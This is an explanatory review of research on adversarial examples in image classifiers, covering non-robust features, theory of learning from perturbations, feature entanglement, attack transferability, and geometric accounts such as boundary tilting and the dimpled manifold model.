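Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then kept the 18,768 of the 50,000 training pictures that it got wrong, and labeled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabeled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

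In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained only on these photographs and labels scored 91.04% on handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues explain such results by the reasons behind a network's mistakes. For example, a partly trained network may have learned that a green background suggests a frog, and so label a horse standing on grass as a frog. A new network can still learn from that wrong label that green backgrounds go with frogs, which helps on real frogs. They accept that something similar happens in their own experiments. They think the new network learns features from the first one. It can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture. The perturbations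 must also contain some features that are useful on ordinary pictures, because otherwise the new network would learn only useless ones and do badly.

One difference between the experiments supports this reply. In Wallace's datasets, the old network chose the labels, so the labels could carry information about that network. In D_det, the true class alone determines the label, so every dog is labeled as a frog whatever the old network computes. The old network affects the dataset only through the changed pixels. Even if the new network is copying the old one, the information that makes the copy accurate on ordinary dogs and frogs has to be in the perturbations.

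But Wallace's objection does limit what "information" means here. In another example, he scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave each a random label of 0 or 1, and trained a small network that memorised all the labels. He then attacked the points and trained a second network on the attacked points with their wrong labels. It classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would give about 16. The original labels follow no pattern a feature could capture, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. This is one small example, tested on the same points the first network had memorised, so it does not show that copying an arbitrary boundary would work on new pictures, as it would have to for D_det.

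Slightly more labelled points than input dimensions can be enough to determine a linear classifier's whole decision boundary. If the same were true of deep networks, enough adversarial examples could determine even the parts of the boundary that depend on robust features. Engstrom and colleagues argue that it isn't, because deep networks can represent far more complicated boundaries, and they mention a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. They also have a more direct counterexample in Nakkiran's attacks. These fooled the original network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Their labels matched the original network's outputs just as well as the labels in D_det did, so agreement with the network cannot fully explain why training on D_det works.

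*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* offers a geometric explanation that also doesn't rely on non-robust features. In a simple version, all real pictures of cats and guacamole lie on a flat sheet. The original network's boundary stays close to the sheet, dipping a distance ε below each cat and rising ε above each bowl of guacamole. Anything above the boundary counts as a cat. An attack moves a cat down by 2ε, to a point below the boundary, or moves guacamole up by 2ε, to a point above it. The attacked pictures form a warped sheet, and the new network learns to separate them using the swapped labels, so the lowered cats count as guacamole. If its boundary follows the warped sheet as closely as the old boundary followed the flat one, it passes ε above each lowered cat, which is where the old boundary was. The original cats are above this boundary, so the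 new network classifies them correctly.

In this model, height is unrelated to a real image's class, since all real images have a height of zero. The new network succeeds because it learns from the attacks where the old boundary was. But this explanation works only if the new boundary bends around individual images, because a flat boundary at height zero would separate the lowered cats from the raised guacamole while leaving every real image exactly on the boundary. The model also doesn't by itself explain why a new network learns nothing from Nakkiran's attacks, which cross the old boundary too.

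### When theory predicts that the method works

Later work has proved that networks can learn from perturbations in some simplified settings. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. They assumed that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching pixel values) is close to zero. They used an earlier theorem, which states that after long training, the answer of such a network to a new picture z is the sign of

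$$F(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\, y_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where xₙ is one of the N training pictures, yₙ is its label, λₙ is a positive weight, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ is the inner product of xₙ and z. In effect, each training picture votes for its own label, with a strength that depends on how similar it is to z.

The best attack on this rule moves a picture along the direction S = Σ λₙyₙxₙ, a weighted sum of all the training pictures, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. For a target label tₙ, the perturbation is εtₙS/‖S‖, which may look like noise even though it is made from the training pictures.

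Suppose someone trains a new network on the attacked pictures with their target labels. Its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|S\|}$$

where the λ′ₙ are the new network's weights. The first term is the effect of the mislabelled pictures and the second is the effect of the perturbations. The target labels have dropped out of the second term because each one appears twice, once in the perturbation and once as the training label, and tₙ² is always 1. All the perturbations therefore push the new network towards the original network's answer, whichever targets the attacker chose.

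With random targets, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test picture that is slightly similar to all the training pictures, the first term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the second is of order d/√N. With enough training pictures, the second term, from the perturbations, dominates, and the new network makes the same prediction as the old one. The exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest.

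Kumano and colleagues extended the result to attacks that change only a few pixels, and to perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. Using noise also rules out the possibility that networks learn from real examples of the target class in the photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture labeled "horse". Networks trained only on the perturbed noise could still classify natural images.

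The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of the original experiment. The orthogonality condition becomes stricter as N grows, and it can hold only if no training picture is a weighted sum of the others. N therefore can't exceed the number of pixel values in a picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so the theorem can't apply to the full training set of 50,000 pictures.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed this restriction in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved a similar agreement between the two networks for any data distribution, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. They still assumed two classes, random target labels and an output layer whose weights stay fixed during training.

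Both papers therefore explain D_rand better than D_det. The first paper discusses reversed labels, which correspond to D_det, but only by also assuming that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. That assumption is close to what D_det was meant to demonstrate, so the argument is not independent support. Kumano and colleagues also do not establish whether the features in the perturbations are robust. A blend of whole training pictures would contain both robust and non-robust features, which is consistent with the leak that Goh measured.

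### From predictive to necessary

The experiments on D_det are good evidence that standard attacks on ordinary image classifiers change patterns that predict the label on new pictures. This is the weakest of the four senses in which accuracy could need the vulnerability. The finding applies to networks trained on labelled pictures, and the same patterns may be less useful under other training objectives.

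The results don't show how much the original network relied on these patterns. The network trained on D_det had to use the perturbations, because nothing else in its training data helped it classify ordinary pictures. The original network was trained on correctly labeled pictures, so it could also learn to recognize a dog by its ears and legs. Its 95.3% accuracy could depend heavily on fragile patterns or hardly at all. In either case, training on D_det would give above-chance accuracy as long as the original network was sensitive to those patterns.

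Training on the other two datasets gave accuracies of 85.4% (robust) and 87.7% (non-robust). These add up to more than 100%, so the two kinds of feature can't each account for a separate share of the correct answers. Most of the information must be available in both forms, and a network that lost one could still get most pictures right using the other. The ten-point gap between 85.4% and 95.3% also doesn't measure the need for fragile patterns, because some information is lost in building the robust dataset. The adversarially trained network whose activations were used to build it had a standard accuracy of 90.8%.

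Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an example of a fragile feature that is predictive but unnecessary. Each example in their artificial dataset has two input values. Both values help predict the class, and many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Ordinary training finds a boundary that uses both values and is vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the fragile value, and the classifier is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

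## Whether non-robust features are separate from robust ones

If accurate networks use fragile features, a developer may be unable to delete those features and keep the rest, because a fragile feature may respond to a small part of something that a robust feature also detects. In that case the fragile features are not a separate set, and removing one also removes real evidence about the object. Ilyas and colleagues built a separate dataset for each kind of feature, which encouraged the idea that the fragile ones could simply be deleted.

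### The entanglement hypothesis

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many fragile features respond to small patterns that normally occur as parts of larger, recognisable ones. For example, a robust feature may respond to a dog's whole head, and a fragile one to the texture of its nose. An attacker limited to small changes can add a faint trace of that texture to a picture of a cat, but not a whole dog's head. Springer and colleagues call such fragile features "entangled" with robust ones.

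Fragile features could instead respond to artifacts of the dataset. If most of the dog pictures came from one camera whose sensor left a faint pattern, that pattern would predict the label "dog" even though it has nothing to do with dogs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures can't distinguish the two explanations, because detecting noses and detecting the sensor pattern would both improve it.

Springer and colleagues therefore took networks trained mainly on fragile features and tested them on pictures in which only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only artifacts should do no better than chance. They built the training datasets like D_rand, with random labels, and D_det, with labels changed by a fixed rule. They made the test pictures like the robust dataset, by matching the activations of networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks of different sizes.

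The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine classes.

| Network whose activations the test pictures match | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, fixed rule | ImageNet-9, random labels | ImageNet-9, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test pictures) | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
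| Ordinary network | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Trained to resist 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Trained to resist 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Trained to resist 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Trained to resist 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

The networks trained with random labels are poor evidence for entanglement, because their accuracy of 21% to 23% on the robust CIFAR-10 pictures is about what Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone. The fixed labeling rule controls for this leak. Springer and colleagues argue that under this rule only entangled features could raise accuracy above chance, and that the measured accuracy is a lower bound on what such features can achieve.

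On ImageNet-9, the networks trained with the fixed rule were about twice as accurate as chance, which is reasonable evidence that some fragile features are entangled. On CIFAR-10, they were only one to four percentage points above chance. The rows for budgets of 1/2 and 1 are the most informative, because a network that resists attacks only up to a budget of 1/16 may still use features that a larger attack can reverse. The experiment does not show what share of fragile features is entangled, so artifacts could still account for many of them.

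Non-robust features are harder to pick out for deletion because they are entangled with robust ones, not a separate kind of noise in the data. Deleting them may still reduce accuracy only slightly where robust features carry the same information.

### Why slightly robust networks produce the most transferable attacks

A dog's head has many small details, and any of them may be enough to predict the label. One ordinary network might learn the texture of the nose and another the edge of the ear, and the two could be equally accurate while sharing few features. Training a network to resist very small attacks discourages it from using the most fragile details. Springer and colleagues expected more networks to share the features that remain.

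In one test, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified pictures built from other networks' activations. It got 58.3% right when the pictures came from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks of size up to 1/16. Accuracy fell back to 56.3% when that network was trained to resist attacks of size up to 1. The slightly robust network's features were therefore easier for a new network to use than those of an ordinary or much more robust network.

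In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), the same researchers used slightly robust networks to attack other networks. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and gave each one a random wrong target class. They optimised the attacks against ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255, then tested the altered photographs on other networks. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target class.

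| Network under attack | Ordinary source network | Source trained to resist 0.1 | Source trained to resist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a convolutional network | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2, a convolutional network | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture, while a transformer like ViT divides it into patches and relates them to one another. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never carried over to the two transformers. After a little adversarial training of the source network, attacks carried over much more often, even to CLIP, which was trained with a different objective. Springer and colleagues concluded that the features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every ordinary network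 they tested, although ordinary networks may overlap little with one another. They think attacks made on highly robust networks carry over less well because those networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use.

The source networks in this experiment were robust only to tiny changes, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Changing every value in a standard 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 24, or 240 times that budget. The most transferable features were therefore still fragile against the attack. A developer who wanted to delete the fragile features would have to choose a cut-off, because the networks don't provide one.

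### Fragile features in other kinds of learning

The experiments with relabelled pictures measured usefulness by training networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the same features are useful when a network learns without labels. They compared supervised classification with three self-supervised methods, in which the training task comes from the pictures themselves:

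- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar activations.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches of a picture.
- In a diffusion model, it learns to remove random noise from a picture.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained encoders on them with each method. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of activations. They then used the same dataset's labels to fit a linear classifier to those activations, and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means that no accuracy was lost.

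| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion model | 0.831 | 0.512 |

The non-robust features were slightly more useful than the robust ones in supervised classification, but they lost about half or more of their usefulness under the other methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they scored 0.645 in supervised classification and between 0.074 and 0.141 under the other methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning patterns that help with one way of learning but carry little general information about the picture.

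The same pattern held in reverse. A new contrastive network trained on fragile features extracted from another contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network trained on the same features reached only 18.71%. Attacks also transferred poorly. An attack on the contrastive training objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But the separation was not complete, since an attack that pushed the encoder's activations as far as possible from their original values lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

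### Useful for one task or for all

Li and colleagues call a feature truly useful only if it works for every method of learning, and score it by its worst result. Ilyas and colleagues made the narrower claim that non-robust features predict the label, which a feature can do without helping with other tasks. For example, the slightly ragged edge of a mole is a real sign of skin cancer and may help a doctor recognise it, but a system trained to fill in missing parts of a photograph could smooth the edge with hardly any increase in its error.

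Li and colleagues compare fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. The comparison fails in one respect, because a backdoor pattern doesn't occur in ordinary test pictures and learning it wouldn't help a network classify them. Networks trained on the non-robust dataset do classify ordinary pictures well, so at least some of the patterns they learned must occur in those pictures.

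The design of the experiment also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. In the non-robust dataset, a picture labeled "dog" may look like a ship, with only a faint pattern connecting it to the label. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, so little in its training favors preserving that pattern over the clearly visible ship. In the robust dataset, the dog is visible. Part of the difference in the table may therefore reflect how much of each picture the features make up, rather than how useful they are for recognizing dogs in ordinary pictures.

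The results show that a fragile feature's usefulness depends on the training objective, which weakens any claim that all networks need the same fragile features. But changing the objective did not remove the vulnerability. When Li and colleagues trained the three kinds of self-supervised encoder on ordinary images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was between 0.22% and 3.41%. Networks trained with different objectives seem to have learned different fragile features.

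The results for CLIP also suggest that the boundary between training methods is less sharp than the term "shortcuts" implies. Attacks designed against an ordinary classifier hardly affected CLIP, as Li and colleagues would predict, but attacks designed against slightly robust classifiers often did. Features that are a little less fragile can therefore matter to networks with different training objectives.

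### Robust features under a stronger attack

Deleting fragile features would be of little use if networks trained on the remaining features were not robust. To test this, Li and colleagues trained encoders on the robust dataset and attacked them with AutoAttack, again at 4/255. The robust dataset made almost no difference. Robust accuracy was 0.23% for contrastive learning, 2.73% for masked image modelling and 2.54% for the diffusion model, compared with 0.22%, 2.33% and 3.41% after training on ordinary images.

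For supervised networks, the reported robustness depends on the version of Li and colleagues' paper. The conference version reported a robust accuracy of 3.65% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 15.71% under PGD. A later revision raised the AutoAttack figure to 18.93% and reported 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The revision accordingly softened the conclusion from poor robustness to limited robustness.

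Small choices in training also had a large effect on robustness. Randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures raised a supervised network's robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 8.24% to 19.49%, while its standard accuracy rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%. The robust dataset can therefore give a supervised network some resistance, but it doesn't reliably produce a robust network, and it gave the self-supervised encoders almost no resistance.

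### Fragile features that researchers have visualised

The datasets show fragile features only indirectly, through what networks learn from the data, while Goh's linear features are explicit. He built the one made of many weak patterns by adding up every pattern whose robustness fell below a threshold, each with the sign that agreed with the label. His basic patterns are at right angles to one another, so a linear classifier could delete the fragile ones without changing the others. A deep network doesn't come with a list of such patterns.

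Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derived such a list for extremely wide networks. A network that is wide enough and trained in small enough steps behaves like kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a new picture's label from its similarity to the training pictures. The neural tangent kernel Θ measures that similarity. Two pictures are similar if the same small changes to the network's weights would change its outputs for both in the same direction.

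Let X be the training pictures, Y their labels, and Θ(z, X) the list of similarities between a new picture z and each training picture. After long training, the network's output is

$$f(z)=\sum_i f^{(i)}(z),\qquad f^{(i)}(z)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(z,X)^{\top}v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y$$

The vectors vᵢ and numbers λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the table of similarities among the training pictures. Each eigenvector has one weight for each training picture, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the overall similarity it accounts for. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each term f⁽ⁱ⁾ as a feature. They call a feature useful if it classifies better than chance on its own, and robust if it keeps some of that accuracy under attack.

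Most of the robust features had large eigenvalues, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues faster. After training time t, it has learned a share 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of each feature, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the feature's eigenvalue. By the time a feature with an eigenvalue of 100 is 63% learned, one with an eigenvalue of 1 is 1% learned. The network therefore learns mostly robust features first and the more fragile ones later. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) offers a proof that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

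Tsilivis and Kempe visualised each feature by calculating its contribution to an adversarial perturbation, and found some that were useful but had almost no robustness. The features looked similar across several network designs. Since the calculation needs only the data and the network's design, they could compute attacks before training, and these attacks worked on wide two-layer networks trained afterwards. The non-robust features in this setting therefore don't depend on a particular training run. Networks used in practice are narrower and change their features during training, so they may use different ones.

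Because the kernel's features can be listed explicitly, Tsilivis and Kempe could test directly what happens when the less robust ones are deleted. They ranked the features by robustness and rebuilt the classifier from only the most robust ones. On CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, the rebuilt classifier was somewhat robust and did best with an intermediate number of features. On the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, no selection of features gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. They concluded that the robust features of ordinary networks are probably not enough for robust classification.

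A sum of robust features can be fragile because the features often disagree. Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −3.5 to the score of a picture whose correct answer is positive. The total is 0.5, so the answer is right. An attack that lowers each contribution by 0.3 gives 2.7, 0.7 and −3.8. Every contribution keeps its sign, but the total is now −0.4 and the answer is wrong. Removing features that are fragile on their own does not prevent this.

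Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of practical networks during adversarial training and found that the kernel gained new robust features and put much more weight on robust features relative to fragile ones. A developer therefore may not be able to make an ordinary network robust just by removing parts of it, because the network may lack some of the robust features it needs.

### What fragile features mean for interpretability

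Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes in terms people can understand, such as a unit that detects wheels or ears. If a network's accuracy depends partly on fragile features that look like noise to people, an explanation that mentions only recognisable things will leave out part of how the network works. A complete explanation might still exist, but it would have to use statistical descriptions that don't match human intuition.

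The argument holds only if networks rely on these patterns and people can't interpret them. The evidence that networks rely on them is incomplete, because the experiments with relabelled pictures did not measure reliance. The kernel features don't establish reliance either, since a pattern can exist in the data without a particular trained network using it.

Entanglement casts doubt on the claim that non-robust features have no meaning people could recognise. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen for its effect on the network's response, and it may look nothing like what normally causes that response. If a non-robust feature responds to the texture of dogs' noses, the perturbation may look like static, but a researcher who examined the photographs that activate the feature might see what they have in common. A perturbation that looks like noise is therefore weak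 evidence that the feature is meaningless to people. Springer and colleagues suggest on these grounds that non-robust features may be more interpretable than they appear, although they inferred this from classification accuracy and did not ask people to identify any features.

Intuitive explanations of entangled features are more likely to hold for ordinary pictures than for attacked ones. "Detects dogs' noses" might describe a unit accurately on every ordinary photograph and still not let a researcher predict that the unit will respond to a cat with a faint pattern added. To predict that, the researcher would also need to know which small part of the nose the unit responds to and how little of it is enough.

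Adversarial training may make features easier to understand. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the kernels of adversarially trained networks contained visually interpretable features, while those of ordinarily trained networks did not. But adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so studying the adversarially trained network does not explain how the ordinary one produces its outputs.

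## Vulnerability in directions that ordinary data do not use

The experiments with relabelled pictures showed that standard adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns. But a classifier can also be vulnerable along a direction that carries no information about the label. In a simple example, the point (1, 0) has the label +1 and the point (−1, 0) has the label −1. A linear classifier with weights (1, 99) computes the score x₁ + 99x₂ and predicts the sign of that score. The scores are +1 and −1, so it classifies both points correctly.

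The distance from a point to a linear classifier's boundary is the size of the point's score divided by the length of the weight vector. For both points this is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+99^2}}\approx 0.0101$$

An attacker can therefore flip the answer by moving a point just over 0.0101, almost entirely along x₂. If a developer sets the weight of 99 to 0, both scores stay the same, so the classifier loses no accuracy, but the attacker must now move the point a distance of 1, about 99 times as far.

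Ordinary training would not make this correction. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. Since x₂ is zero for both points, a weight on x₂ that starts at 99 stays at 99 throughout training. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, would gradually bring it toward zero.

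### Making working networks more vulnerable

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the same thing is possible with real data. They started from classifiers that were fairly robust and made them vulnerable without reducing their accuracy. For a linear classifier with weights w, they look for a direction u of length one such that u·x = 0 for every natural image x. They then replace the weights with

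$$w' = w + k\,u$$

Every natural image keeps its old score, because w′·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x. But its distance to the boundary is now |w·x| / ‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. In the two-point example, w is (1, 0), u is (0, 1) and k is 99.

Most image datasets vary at least slightly in every direction, so Tanay and colleagues used directions in which the images hardly vary. They found these with principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along each. They tested the method on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. As they raised k from 0 to 100 along the last component, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller changes were enough to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7.

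A network with several layers needs a slightly different construction. In the MNIST digits, the pixel in the top left corner is always black, so its value p is zero. Tanay and colleagues added one unit to each hidden layer to pass p along unchanged, and then added kp to the final score for the digit 0. This did not change the network's scores for ordinary digits, but with a large enough k, an attacker can make the network classify an image as 0 by brightening that pixel very slightly.

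They also altered a network without adding any units. The network read house numbers from street photographs with 92.0% accuracy. They changed only the weights of its first layer, so that small movements along the 32 flattest input directions caused large movements along the 32 directions in which the layer's output varied most. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 size of a successful attack fell from 1.5 to 0.067. The method worked best in early layers, because small changes to a picture seldom reach the flat directions of deeper layers.

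Tanay and colleagues planted the weakness in a convolutional network through its training data. They took a picture of an apple and kept only its components in the lowest-variance directions of CIFAR-10, which together hold 0.5% of the variance. This left a pattern too faint for people to see when added to a picture. They trained the network to give one chosen answer whenever the pattern was present. With the pattern in half the training pictures, average accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. The attack still worked when only 0.1% of the training pictures contained the pattern, but became much weaker at 0.01%.

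Tanay and colleagues concluded that the features a network uses to classify natural images need not be the ones that attacks alter. Their experiments show that this is possible, but in each one they had deliberately introduced the vulnerability.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already described how a weakness of this kind might arise by itself. They compare linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which gives a picture the label of the class whose average picture is closest. Its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two averages. Other linear classifiers have boundaries tilted away from this one, and they measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle of this tilt. In the two-point example the angle is about 89.4 degrees.

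Tilting towards a direction of low variance changes few labels. Let θ be the angle of the tilt, v_z the variance along the flat direction and v the variance along the direction the classifier used before. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, tilting from 0 to θ changes the labels of a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta\right)$$

of the data. When v is 1 and v_z is one millionth, a tilt of 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels. A tilt of 89 degrees changes 1.8%, and the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a fifty-seventh of what it was. Where the flat direction has no variance at all, no labels change at any angle below 90 degrees.

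Tanay and Griffin offered this as an alternative to the account by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up because an image has so many pixels. They objected that a unit's ordinary activation also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect is no larger relative to that activation. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the test digits took about the same change per pixel. In their view, a large number of pixels matters only if the boundary tilts towards directions in which the images hardly vary.

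A direction with low variance can still be useful for classification. Suppose the two-point example has more points, and x₁ has the wrong sign on 10% of them, while x₂ is now always +0.01 for the label +1 and −0.01 for the label −1. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is 90% accurate, and its boundary is 1 away from every point. With weights (1, 200), points labelled +1 score 3 or 1 and points labelled −1 score −3 or −1, so the accuracy is 100%. But an attacker can now flip some answers with a change of just over 0.005. No fully accurate classifier could resist changes much above 0.01, because some points with opposite labels are only 0.02 apart. Full accuracy therefore requires vulnerability to small changes in this example, even though x₂ accounts for only about a ten-thousandth of the variance.

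Tanay and Griffin make the same distinction. Some tilt may lower the error rate while making the classifier more vulnerable. Any tilt beyond that of the most accurate classifier adds vulnerability without improving accuracy. They found that regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely, controlled the angle of tilt. With very strong regularisation, their linear classifiers approached the nearest centroid classifier. With too little, they used low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training data and became highly vulnerable. The geometry alone doesn't show how much of a deep network's tilt improves its accuracy.

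### The many directions off a manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the data manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, because the sheet has two dimensions and the room has three. If the CIFAR-10 images lay on a 20-dimensional manifold, the codimension would be 3,052, because the input space has 3,072 dimensions. To be robust, a classifier has to be right at every point within ε of the manifold. Those points fill a tube that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, while the training images lie only on the manifold inside it.

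To vary the codimension separately, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two classes on concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, then added more and more coordinates that were zero for every point. They sampled 1,000 training points on each circle, so there were hardly any gaps between points. As they added coordinates, ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack. This is better evidence about training than the constructed examples, because nobody built in the weakness. Ordinary training left the networks sensitive to coordinates that held no information about the class.

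A classifier can be robust even when the codimension is high. A nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, stayed robust on the same data however many extra coordinates the data had. Moving a point by h in the extra coordinates adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour doesn't change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that this classifier is robust when the training points cover the manifold densely enough.

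They also trained networks adversarially on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart. Attacks well inside the training budget of 1 still succeeded, and became easier as the codimension grew. They attribute this to adversarial training covering only a ball around each training point, because in high codimension these balls fill a tiny share of the tube around the planes. Training on 6,498 points instead of 450 made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a nearest neighbour classifier with the original 450.

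On the circles, most attacks pointed almost directly off the manifold. In the plane without extra coordinates, 88% were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle, and with a codimension of 500 the share was 93%. These figures do not show that attacks use directions irrelevant to the class. In the plane, moving directly off a circle changes the radius, which is what separates the two classes, so an attack can point off the manifold and still be relevant to the class. With a codimension of 500, almost any random direction would be within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle.

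### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that training could produce such boundaries in two phases. A new network's boundary is randomly placed and may pass well above the sheet of real images in some regions, so that the cats and bowls of guacamole below it all get the same label. In the clinging phase, training pulls the boundary down wherever that label is wrong, until the boundary lies close to the whole sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, training bends the boundary slightly up or down around individual images to put each on its correct side.

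Both phases appeared in experiments on small artificial datasets. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary dropped during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. The evidence for a separate clinging phase is weaker for this network because the distance was already small before training began.

Suppose an image at position x on the sheet and height h above it gets the score Gh + b(x), where G is the network's sensitivity to height. The boundary lies at height −b(x)/G, so a larger G makes the dimples shallower and attacks easier. In this model, real images have a height of zero, so they score b(x) whatever the value of G. A developer who could set G to zero would therefore lose no accuracy, as with the weight of 99.

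Shamir and colleagues nevertheless expect a more robust network to be less accurate. They argue that a large G makes training easier because the boundary doesn't have to bend so sharply. This doesn't follow from the formula, because b(x) must change just as quickly between neighbouring images of cats and guacamole whatever the value of G. Any benefit would have to come from real networks using the same weights to compute both terms.

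To compare attacks on and off the manifold, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to fewer numbers (from 3,072 to 128 for CIFAR-10) and then rebuilds it. They counted a direction as along the manifold if the rebuilt picture could change in that direction. They then ran PGD three times: without restriction, only along the manifold, and only at right angles to it.

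The table gives the average distances these attacks needed. The first two columns give the approximate share of a perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold. These shares are converted from average ratios that Shamir and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Share along the manifold, unrestricted attack | Share along the manifold, random change | Distance on the manifold, relative to the unrestricted attack | Distance off the manifold, relative to the unrestricted attack |
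|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 570% | 102% |

Attacks off the manifold needed hardly more distance than unrestricted ones, while attacks along it needed about four to six times as much. Attacks off the manifold looked like noise, but those along it made meaningful visible changes, such as painting the grass blue to turn a plane into a ship.

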